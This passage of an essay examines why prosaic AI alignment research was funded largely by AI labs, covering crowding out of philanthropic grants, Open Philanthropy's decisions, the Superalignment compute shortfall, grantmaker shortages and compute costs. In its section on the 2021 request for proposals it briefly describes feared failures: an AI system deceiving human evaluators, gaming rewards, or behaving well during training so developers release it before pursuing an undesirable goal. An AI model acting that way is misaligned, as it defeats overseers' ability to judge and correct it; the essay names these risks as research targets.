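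The date matters here. In 2017 OpenAI had no products, so the researchers who taught a simulated robot to do backflips from human feedback were not doing product development. The cost of their work belongs in *B*, except for the part that donors paid. By 2022 OpenAI was training InstructGPT on its customers' requests, and a company with no interest in alignment would have had good reason to pay for much of the same work.

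Excluding all human-feedback papers would be going too far, but it shows how much the estimate depends on them. If each of the 80 papers cost the same, removing these 31 reduces *B* from $32 million to about $20 million and the prosaic share in the 2023 example from 57% to 52%. The share would fall further if human-feedback papers cost more than the others. The grant share would still be at least slightly too low as long as any of the labs' prosaic work counted.

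### Work that labs did not publish

Unpublished work pushes the estimate the other way. Labs may leave a result unpublished because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody has time to write it up. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, since describing a defence can help people get round it. McAleese relied partly on authorship when he counted OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety researchers, so he would have missed some who published nothing.

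Most of this hidden research is probably prosaic, because it concerns the systems that labs are building and selling. It would therefore increase *B* without reducing *b*. If the labs spent $64 million in 2023, twice McAleese's central estimate, the prosaic share in the example would be 67% and the error would be 27 percentage points.

### What a grant share does measure

A grant share is a good measure of what a funder chose to add to existing work. Delaney and colleagues wrote their review partly to inform such choices. They warned that funders who ignore the labs may pay for work a lab would do anyway. They suggested funding research that differs from what the labs do, so that the field does not depend on one approach.

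The measure works best for grants with a specific purpose, such as the one to Mila. It works badly for general support, because the funder may not have been choosing between kinds of research. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, it said that much of its other work on AI risk aimed to build a field that could respond to many possible futures, and that it prioritized this over supporting any particular line of research.

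Even if every grant is classified correctly, the totals can give the wrong impression of a funder's views. Suppose all the philanthropists in the 2023 example want half of the field's money to go to prosaic work. The labs already spend $32 million on it, so the philanthropists give it only $24 million, or 30% of their $80 million, to reach half of the $112 million total. Their grants would look the same if they thought little of prosaic research and would have given it 30% regardless of what the labs spent.

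## Did funders leave prosaic work to the labs because the labs were paying?

Some donors left prosaic work to the labs because the labs were paying, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, mostly did not. In 2017 the head of its technical safety work thought prosaic research was more promising than agent foundations, and it funded prosaic research both inside and outside the labs. The clearest example of a donor discouraged by a lab's wealth is an individual with much less money to give than Open Philanthropy.

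Crowding out means that funders would have given more to prosaic work if the labs had spent less on it. Small grants for prosaic work wouldn't prove that this happened, because the labs may have added their own money to the field without changing anyone else's giving.

### How much crowding out to expect

Even a funder that tracks the labs' budgets closely should usually cut its own prosaic grants by much less than the labs spend. Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between prosaic work and agent foundations. It thinks that each doubling of spending on either one brings as much progress as the last, and that a doubling for prosaic work is worth three times as much as one for agent foundations. It should then aim for three dollars of spending on prosaic work for every dollar on agent foundations, so it gives $7.5 million to prosaic work and $2.5 million to agent foundations.

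Now the labs start spending $6 million on prosaic work. The total is $16 million, and the best division is $12 million for prosaic work and $4 million for agent foundations. The funder therefore gives $6 million to prosaic work and $4 million to agent foundations. The labs' spending has reduced the funder's prosaic grants by $1.5 million, or 25 cents for each dollar the labs spend.

If prosaic work is *w* times as important, the funder's prosaic grants are

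*w* / (*w* + 1) × (*G* + *B*) − *B*,

where *G* is the funder's budget and *B* is the labs' spending. Each extra lab dollar reduces those grants by 1/(*w* + 1) dollars, as long as the funder still gives to both. Crowding out is thus 50% for a funder who values the two equally and only 10% for one who thinks prosaic work nine times as important.

The best evidence of crowding out would be a statement from a funder, written at the time, that it was giving less because a lab was already paying. A drop in prosaic grants after a lab's team grew would also be evidence, but there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, the same year that OpenAI's safety work sped up.

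### What Open Philanthropy thought in 2017

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, compared the two kinds of research in detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design is MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. It aims at a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside.

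Dewey agreed with MIRI that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry if nobody could describe what an advanced system was doing. He doubted that agent foundations would provide that description. He had found no case in which researchers used a complete set of axioms to design a working AI system or fix one. Most AI researchers were unenthusiastic about agent foundations, including Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, whose opinion he weighed heavily.

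He preferred an approach he called learning to reason from humans, which trains a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He based this view largely on Christiano's writing.

| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| Mature agent design research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they had little other alignment research | about 20% |
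| It would still do so if they also had a reasonable amount of other alignment research | about 10% |
| Agent design research will apply to advanced AI systems | 25%, with a question mark |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75%, with a question mark |

The drop from 20% to 10% does not fit the crowding-out account well. In the invented example, lab spending on prosaic work makes a grant for agent foundations relatively more attractive. But Dewey thought that progress on other alignment research would make agent foundations less necessary, which is a reason to fund it less as the labs do more.

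Dewey did take neglect into account. Other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect agent foundations, so a grant there could make a large difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand with more money. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and AI risk well, and agent foundations attracted little support from AI researchers.

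Dewey concluded that he was significantly keener to support other technical work. He also wanted enough agent foundations research to continue that people could find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that, and was "ambivalent" about paying for it to grow. So MIRI got some money partly because its work was neglected, but that neglect didn't make Dewey want to leave prosaic research to others.

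One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to attack, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems. Their disagreement was about which research would work and did not involve the labs' budgets.

### Why the MIRI grant grew

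Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy said it wasn't convinced of the value of MIRI's approach compared with other safety research, had trouble judging the quality of the results, and feared that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

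Open Philanthropy gave reasons other than lab spending for its large grant to MIRI, though the timing alone could suggest crowding out, since OpenAI's safety team was growing in the same period. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer stand out as much. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views.

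Open Philanthropy said that MIRI's work was more likely to prove extremely valuable because it was so different from other safety research. That is an argument for variety, and it would hold even if every other safety group depended on grants.

The amounts don't suggest that Open Philanthropy was leaving prosaic work to others. Across the ten 2017 grants sorted in the previous section, groups outside the labs received about $4.2 million for mainly prosaic work, slightly more than MIRI received. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million, which a funder that wanted labs to pay for their own research would be unlikely to do.

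### Donors who looked for neglected work

Smaller donors could consult a guide by Larks, who reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021 and tried to judge each organisation's output against its budget. Larks compares this job to a securities analyst's in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*.

In the first of these reviews, Larks thought OpenAI seemed to be doing some good work but doubted that it was the best place for extra donations, because it apparently had $1 billion in pledges. This is a clear example of crowding out. The pledge figure was misleading, however, since OpenAI's nonprofit received only $13.8 million in 2016. Donors respond to what they think a lab can afford, so announcing large pledges can deter them even when most of the money hasn't arrived.

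Larks also asked whether researchers who didn't care about safety would have produced the same paper anyway. MIRI did very well on this test. Larks thought its 2016 move towards machine learning might have been a mistake, partly because mainstream researchers could do that work, but admitted that they mostly hadn't done it. A donor who applies this test may decline to fund work that nobody is doing, which is worse for the neglected subject than ordinary crowding out.

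In 2016, Larks decided to give to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A year later, Larks named the RLHF paper from OpenAI and DeepMind as a possible favourite of the year, but gave mainly to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

Larks's rule was to support good researchers who needed money, which excluded rich university groups as well as rich companies. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had started with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy and others, and in 2017 it wasn't looking for more. Larks thought its research was good but passed it over, and said that a request for more money might change the decision.

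Christiano's small fund for unusual topics and applicants seems at first to follow the same logic. He was working at OpenAI when he wrote his August 2017 call for proposals, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017). He planned to give away about $120,000 that year, at $10,000 per month of full-time work, and described his suggested topics as particularly likely to be neglected.

Many of those topics were prosaic, including amplification, robustness, training with very few reward labels, and understanding how machine-learning models work internally. OpenAI published its amplification experiments the following year, so Christiano was offering outsiders money to work on an idea he was also developing at a lab. He gave no sign that he wanted to avoid duplicating OpenAI's research. He said the fund had no connection with his employers and that he would probably choose areas he already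 understood, since he could judge those most easily.

### Did OpenAI take support away from MIRI?

If labs crowd out grants for prosaic work, we would expect some of that money to go to groups like MIRI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman expected OpenAI to have the opposite effect. He published it around April of that year, just after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

He thought that if OpenAI and DeepMind were working on things that would lead to superintelligence, a second strong lab would encourage a race and tempt both to neglect safety. He thought it more likely that their work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would be presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, and would draw attention and resources away from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

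Hoffman suspected that long-term safety organisations would find it harder to raise money. The OpenAI grant was already larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley centre combined. He was also concerned that Karnofsky would spend part of his time on OpenAI's board, and that newcomers who wanted to work on safety would hear about OpenAI first.

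MIRI's finances don't support the prediction about money, at least in the short run. It spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and $1.9 million in 2017, and planned to spend $3.5 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support, and MIRI received donations from people who had made money in the cryptocurrency boom. MIRI might have grown faster without OpenAI, and donations from a cryptocurrency boom are weak evidence about ordinary donors. Hoffman's worry about talent is harder to test, but the labs later hired many of the best-known safety researchers.

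One commenter replied that people would take safety more seriously if it came from an organisation that also did excellent AI research, since MIRI had often struggled to get people to listen. If so, lab spending would attract outside money to prosaic work. The later surge of safety papers from universities is consistent with this, though ChatGPT's success explains it at least as well.

Open Philanthropy's later giving also counts against large-scale crowding out. In 2021, when the labs' safety teams were bigger than ever, its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over up to two years for work on deep-learning systems. Applicants could come from universities or companies, or work independently. In early 2025, less than a year after OpenAI broke up its main alignment team, Open Philanthropy planned to spend another $40 million on technical safety research.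 The timing is weak evidence for crowding out, which predicts more grants when a lab cuts back, because Open Philanthropy's grants were already growing.

### Should funders leave it to the labs?

A funder can value prosaic research and still choose to fund what the labs neglect. If the labs have already paid for the most useful prosaic experiments, another dollar will do less good there than on a promising subject that has almost no money. Delaney and colleagues gave two other reasons for funding neglected work: to avoid duplicating what the labs do and to keep the field from depending on one approach.

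Larks also thought that prosaic research probably brings dangerous AI closer if it makes present-day systems safer without addressing the larger problems, and so didn't want to give it much credit. A donor who believes this should avoid such research even if no lab is paying for it.

The first objection is that lab research is less independent. The invented example counts a dollar of lab research as equal to a dollar of outside research, but an outsider can more easily publish a result that embarrasses a lab. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or lose their vested equity. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

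A funder who thinks lab research is worth half as much as the same research done outside should count only half of the labs' spending. In the example, the labs' $6 million then reduces prosaic grants by $750,000 instead of $1.5 million.

Lab research also depends on the company's plans, which can change quickly. A funder who leaves a subject to a lab may find a year later that nobody is working on it.

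### What happened to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A philanthropist reading the announcement could reasonably have concluded that this research now had all the money it needed. OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. By one later estimate, that compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, several times what Open Philanthropy had granted to AI safety by then.

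The team never got it, according to about six people Kahn interviewed. Its regular allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was far smaller, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later spoke to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker. They estimated its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, and one researcher said that most of it was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

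Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, or 5% a year for four years. One of Kahn's sources said it could even have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI had also pledged the 20% to the problem, not only to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. But when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

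Leike resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence, though one said it had existed from the beginning. Either way, the programme depended heavily on one executive's standing.

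OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved them into its broader research division rather than keeping them separate. The move has some merit, because safety researchers may have more influence on a model if they work beside the people training it. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development, whereas the team had existed to prepare for systems that nobody had built yet.

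In December 2023 the team had published its experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, so anybody could still build on that work. But Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers followed Sutskever and Leike out of OpenAI, including John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*.

Outside groups aren't permanent either. MIRI gave up most of its research for policy work, and FTX's bankruptcy ended its Future Fund. By late 2021 Oxford University had stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money. Superalignment shows that a lab's promise is a poor reason for funders not to support a subject, but a grant to a nonprofit doesn't guarantee that the work will continue.

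A company can reduce the risk by paying people it doesn't employ. Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before he decided in spring 2023 on an in-house team. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute said OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million to the £27 million fund the institute runs for outside alignment research. OpenAI's contribution is under 1% of what the Superalignment pledge might have been worth, but its executives don't decide each quarter how much of the money researchers may use.

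## Were there too few researchers outside the labs to fund?

Before about 2021, philanthropists struggled to find people outside the labs who were ready to lead prosaic research. Few people had both the machine-learning skills and an interest in alignment, and the labs had hired several of those who did. Universities had plenty of researchers with the right skills, though, and when Open Philanthropy openly offered them money in 2021, it found about two dozen people to fund.

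A shortage of people can explain the labs' large role only if it kept funders from spending money they were willing to spend on prosaic work. The shortage could have been of researchers, of founders willing to start and run an organisation, or of grantmakers able to tell good proposals from bad ones. A lack of grantmakers is easy to mistake for a lack of researchers, because both result in few grants.

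### What funders said they were short of

In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy, but his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a shortage of both researchers and grantmakers. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. He thought some existing safety organisations could use much more money, but few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and leading researchers in that field had little professional reason to work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy was also shorter of senior staff time than of money. The labs themselves had only a handful of safety researchers at the time.

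A year later his colleague Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, was more hopeful about finding researchers. He thought academic machine learning already had people with the skills for alignment research, but he didn't know where to find people to study AI strategy, meaning how governments and companies should act as AI becomes more powerful. Alignment needed professors who could take on students, students who wanted to work on the problem, and workshops where they could meet, and it was hard to get any of these without the others.

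Dewey found it easier than expected to agree with AI researchers on useful projects. But Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain, so his team spent a lot of time talking to professors and students before settling on a project. Each new academic grantee therefore required substantial staff time as well as money.

Ought, a nonprofit doing prosaic work on how people split up hard questions, had money but couldn't find enough people. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it only $50,000 in 2019. The fund's managers understood that hiring limited Ought more than funding did, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019). Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* lists larger grants from elsewhere of $525,000 in May 2018, $1 million in November 2019 and $1.6 million in January 2020.

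### Early attempts to create grantees

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, ran the first large grant round for AI safety in 2015. Elon Musk gave it $10 million to distribute, according to Coefficient Giving, and Open Philanthropy added money. A panel of experts reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy says Dario Amodei played a valuable part in the panel's meetings, and one of Open Philanthropy's staff helped redesign budgets for some projects.

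Karnofsky noted that many strong academics applied, which suggests that at least some university researchers were willing to do this work if someone paid for it. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the grants led to growth in small technical projects in 2016, and most of the money for academic technical safety research came through the institute. Farquhar hoped that people trained on these projects would be free to join larger centres when the grants ended. He also worried that several grants would run out at the same time in 2018.

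The Future of Life Institute planned a second round of grants for 2018. Its *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) took many of its suggestions from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's agent foundations agenda. One suggested topic was how a system could learn a reward function from limited human feedback, which was close to what OpenAI and DeepMind had just done with RLHF.

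Open Philanthropy concentrated its grants on a few senior professors. Its first big grant in the field was $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, out of about $7.5 million it had given to AI risk by October 2016, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It made a grant to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal in 2017. Such grants typically paid for some of a professor's time and much of several students' time, so the grants could produce new researchers as well as papers. Open Philanthropy also gave other professors small planning grants while discussing possible projects with them.

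In 2018 Open Philanthropy began paying doctoral students directly. It picked seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years, according to Open Philanthropy. That is roughly $36,000 per fellow per year. Applicants needed academic excellence, technical knowledge, and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research.

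Lack of money can't explain why the class was so small. Doubling it would have cost about $1.2 million more over five years, and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI a year earlier. Either few applicants met its standards, or it wanted a small group for other reasons. It did hope the fellows would form a close community, which is easier with seven people than with 50.

The programme could not produce many research leaders quickly, since a doctorate takes about five years. Philanthropists paid to train both Adam Gleave and Collin Burns, but only Gleave set up an organisation that they could fund. Gleave, a fellow in the 2022 class, co-founded the research nonprofit FAR AI, and Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records grants to it of $625,000 in December 2022 and $2.4 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy named Burns a fellow in 2021, when he was about to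 start a doctorate at Berkeley, and by December 2023 he was leading experiments on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

For several years there were few other new grantees. In its review of 2019, Open Philanthropy listed its AI highlights as a second class of fellows and continued support for MIRI and Ought. Of those two organisations, only Ought mainly did prosaic research.

### The 2021 request for proposals

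The best test of the shortage was *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, a request for proposals on deep-learning systems that Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy posted on 28 October 2021. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, even if they had never worked on alignment. Applicants sent a CV, a budget, an estimated duration and a project description of two to five pages, and had to explain how the project would help prevent particular alignment failures.

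Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead worried about developers training very capable systems on rewards from human evaluators. The evaluators might be unable to judge complicated behaviour, or the system might learn to deceive them. A system could also behave well throughout training and then pursue an undesirable goal in a new situation. It might even behave well deliberately so that developers would release it.

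The request set out four directions for research on these problems. The table shows how many of the first named recipients worked on each.

| Direction | Examples of what Open Philanthropy wanted | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Tests for reward hacking and for abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models improve | 2 |
| Enhancing human feedback | Ways to reward good work on tasks that people find hard or expensive to judge | 7 |
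| Interpretability | Translating parts of a neural network into algorithms that people can understand | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe | 7 |
| Other | | 2 |

Much of this was the same research the labs were doing. For example, Open Philanthropy was now offering outsiders money to work on the problem addressed in OpenAI's debate and amplification papers.

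Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* announced awards of $14,459,002 in April 2022. Of the 24 people it named, 19 worked at universities and one at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. It listed no institution for the other four. The awards averaged about $600,000 per person, well below the limit.

Open Philanthropy revised the total up to $15,700,072 in March 2024 and added professors at Stanford, Illinois and Cambridge to the list. It also removed the four people without an institution, possibly because it had moved their grants to separate records. Good Ventures lists a total of $16,604,737 as of May 2025, with one more recipient, at the Technion in Israel. The totals therefore seem to differ because Open Philanthropy kept adding grants to the same record.

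When Open Philanthropy announced the awards, it did not say how many applications it had received, so we can't tell whether it funded most of the good proposals or only a few. A draft of the call for proposals set a limit of $750,000 and a deadline of 1 December. The final version raised the limit to $1 million and moved the deadline to 10 January, and Open Philanthropy then gave applicants another week. These changes suggest that it was not short of money and wanted more or better applications, though funders extend deadlines for many reasons.

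The list of recipients shows that Open Philanthropy had found people who could lead prosaic projects but did not work for a lab or a dedicated safety organisation. Some, such as David Blei of Columbia and Dan Klein of Berkeley, were well-known academics who had made their reputations in mainstream machine learning and language processing. Another, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had worked on alignment since he was a student at Russell's centre.

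That weakens the claim that suitable researchers did not exist, at least by 2021, but it doesn't show that the same request would have succeeded in 2017. Language models were much better by 2021, and a professor who already studied them could take up truthfulness or human feedback without changing subject. In 2017, most of the same people would have had to move further from their own research.

### Competition from the labs

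Lab hiring also contributed to the shortage. Farquhar reported that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and other nonprofit or academic groups to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Only a few dozen people worked on technical safety, so losing even a handful made it much harder for outside groups to find leaders. In the same article, he called for more principal investigators (researchers who can run their own projects) to work on the agenda of *Concrete Problems*. He also urged the safety community to help the new academic centres recruit and keep excellent people.

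A shortage of outside researchers is hard to distinguish from crowding out by the labs, because a lab can reduce outside grants by hiring the people who would have received them, even when a funder was willing to support them. The research still happens, but it appears in a company's accounts rather than a grant database.

Higher pay gave the labs an advantage. OpenAI paid Dario Amodei and Chris Olah roughly $400,000 a year each in the late 2010s. Christiano's fund for independent researchers normally paid less than a third of that, and its whole 2017 budget was enough to employ one person for a year. Christiano warned that many people should take a more traditional job instead of his funding.

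These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because Amodei and Olah were senior researchers and Christiano's applicants might have been beginners. But even at MIRI, an established organisation, the entire budget per research fellow in 2016 was well below what OpenAI paid either man. A nonprofit could have matched those salaries only by employing far fewer people or raising far more money.

University research was much cheaper for a philanthropist to support. If an average recipient of the 2021 request spent $600,000 over two years, that was $300,000 a year, the same amount Farquhar assumed for a single industry researcher. A university grant of that size could pay for several students, because the university usually covers most of the professor's salary. High lab pay made it hard for nonprofits to keep experienced staff, but it did not stop funders from paying for prosaic research at universities.

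Even so, labs sometimes hired academics whom philanthropists had already funded. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto both received grants through the 2021 request and later worked at Anthropic.

Labs also trained people who later worked elsewhere, such as Christiano and the former OpenAI researchers at Redwood. Lab hiring probably reduced the number of possible grantees at first, then increased it once experienced staff began to leave.

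### Were grantmakers the real bottleneck?

Open Philanthropy had very few people to judge technical proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who then led its technical AI safety grantmaking, described the team's history in *New roles on my team* (2023). Dewey ran the programme at first. Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019, and Beckstead later led a team made up of Dewey, Olsson and, half-time, Bergal. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021, the year of the request, and Olsson went to Anthropic.

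For a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled larger grants, such as those to Redwood, while Bergal handled smaller ones, including the request Beckstead had begun. Cotra took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on researchers who had lost funding when FTX collapsed. She held off on further open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications.

This looks like a severe shortage of grantmakers, but it came too late to explain why Open Philanthropy funded so little prosaic work before 2021. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022. That was considerably more than in any of the previous several years, although fewer staff worked on those grants in 2022 and 2023 than between 2015 and 2021. Grants from the 2021 request alone made up more than half of the $25 million.

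How the team found grantees may have mattered more than the team's size. In an open call, 24 recipients applied to Open Philanthropy themselves, whereas Dewey had deliberately built relationships with professors one at a time. His approach made sense when hardly anybody in the field understood what he wanted. But it also meant that a professor who had never met Open Philanthropy's staff was unlikely to get a grant, so the small number of grantees would have made researchers seem scarcer than they were.

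By 2023 the team's size clearly limited its giving. Cotra thought that with more staff her team could readily double its grants or more. Open Philanthropy later set up a second technical team and in 2025 issued a request covering 21 research areas. It planned to spend $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if applications were good enough, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew. The choice of grantmakers therefore affected which research got money as well as how much.

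Luke Muehlhauser makes the strongest case that grantmakers are still in short supply in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, which expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if he hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

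An unconvinced commenter named five organisations that he said could each have used another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and then gives away millions. Muehlhauser replied that some groups were waiting for his staff to review them, while others wanted more varied funders or could not use extra money well enough to meet his standard. Part of the shortage of grantmakers thus comes from how much investigation a funder wants before it gives, since a funder content with a quick check needs far fewer grantmakers.

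### Did grantees appear when the money did?

Several of the best-known groups outside the labs are recent. The Alignment Research Center and Redwood started in 2021, and FAR AI in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million in August 2022. That November, it gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. By McAleese's counts, the number of technical safety researchers outside the labs more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

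This timing fits the idea that the field had lacked people who could lead a team. Redwood and the Alignment Research Center appeared soon after experienced people left OpenAI, and Gleave co-founded FAR AI about four years after Open Philanthropy started its fellowships. But philanthropists also had much more money to give by then, and GPT-3 had made alignment research on language models easier to imagine. Money, training and interest all increased within a couple of years, so we can't tell from the growth in grantees which had been missing.

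The academics who applied for Future of Life Institute grants in 2015 are better evidence that researchers would have accepted earlier offers of funding. Funders could probably have expanded university research on prosaic alignment sooner by making larger and more frequent open calls. Starting new nonprofits would have been harder, because many of the people best able to run them were still at the labs or had not finished their training.

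After FTX's bankruptcy, money became scarce for many applicants. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023). The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because there was less money for the kinds of projects it funded, and by the new standards it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that new funders would help partly because Open Philanthropy could not evaluate enough grants. A shortage of grantees therefore describes this period poorly, although some of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants worked on subjects other than prosaic alignment.

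More recent calls for proposals have drawn far more applications than funders could accept. The first round of the UK's Alignment Project attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, in fields including mathematics, economics and computing.

A funder can receive many applications and still find few good projects. Peter Favaloro, who set up Open Philanthropy's second technical team, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. Yet when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Muehlhauser says that founders are now scarce too. His team had received no good applications for many of the projects it wanted, so in 2026 it closed an open call to give its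 staff more time to find people to start organisations.

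## Did the need for computing power and model access push the work into companies?

The early experiments in prosaic alignment were cheap, so the need for computing power does not explain why the research began in the labs. Training an agent to play one Atari game in the 2017 RLHF experiment cost about $25 in computing. Computing power is a much stronger explanation from 2020, when alignment researchers started to work on large language models that only a few companies could train.

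An outside researcher might have lacked computing power, access to a model, or engineers able to run large experiments. A grant can pay for computing power right away and for engineers more slowly, but it can't buy access to a model that its owner won't share. Lack of access is therefore the most likely of the three to have stopped a willing funder.

### What each kind of research needs

A company can let outsiders use a model without handing it over, usually by selling access through an API, which lets their software send the model text and receive its answers. API access is enough to test whether a model tells the truth or refuses dangerous requests. Researchers need the model's weights (its trained parameters) to see what it computes internally or to retrain it freely. Some questions also require the training data or copies of the model saved partway through training.

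| Research | Computing | Access | Specialist engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as proofs about debate | Almost none | None | No |
| Testing a model's behaviour | Little | API | No |
| Interpretability on a small model | One or a few graphics cards | Weights | Rarely |
| RLHF on a small model | A few graphics cards for days or weeks | Weights | Some |
| RLHF on a leading model | A large cluster | Weights and training software | Yes |
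| How a safety method changes as models grow | Very large at the top end | Weights of similar models in several sizes | Yes |

Only the last two rows clearly favour a company that builds leading models, and hardly anyone was doing that kind of alignment research in 2017.

### The price of an experiment in 2017

The $25 paid to rent a machine with one graphics card for about a day. Christiano and colleagues calculated that the five hours of human judgements needed for the same game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, which is more than the computing cost.

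A published result takes many runs. The Atari graphs in the paper cover seven games and several variants of the method, most of them repeated three times. That is roughly 200 runs, at a total cost of about $5,000. The researchers must have made other runs they never published, but even ten times that amount would have been about an eighth of what OpenAI paid Dario Amodei in 2018.

Philanthropists could easily have paid for this. Christiano's own small fund was offering outsiders $10,000 per month of work that year, enough for 400 Atari runs. Software was no obstacle either, since the team used two free tools, Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow and a collection of test tasks called OpenAI Gym. OpenAI's early experiments on debate and amplification used handwritten digits and toy problems, and universities had everything needed to run them.

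The experiment did require people who could get reinforcement learning to work with deep neural networks, which was difficult in 2017. Many of the best were at DeepMind and OpenAI. A grant for computing would not have fixed this shortage of researchers.

The computing explanation partly holds if it includes the computing power researchers expected to need later. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some of the company's staff noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and came to think that the total computing budget for training might matter most. Someone who believed this in 2016 had a good reason to join a well-funded lab before needing its computers. This may explain some people's career choices, but not why funders didn't pay for more $25 experiments elsewhere in the meantime.

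Christiano thought money was not much of an obstacle either. In 2018, while working at OpenAI, he said that increasing technical safety research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap". He thought changing how AI developers behaved would be far harder.

### What large language models changed

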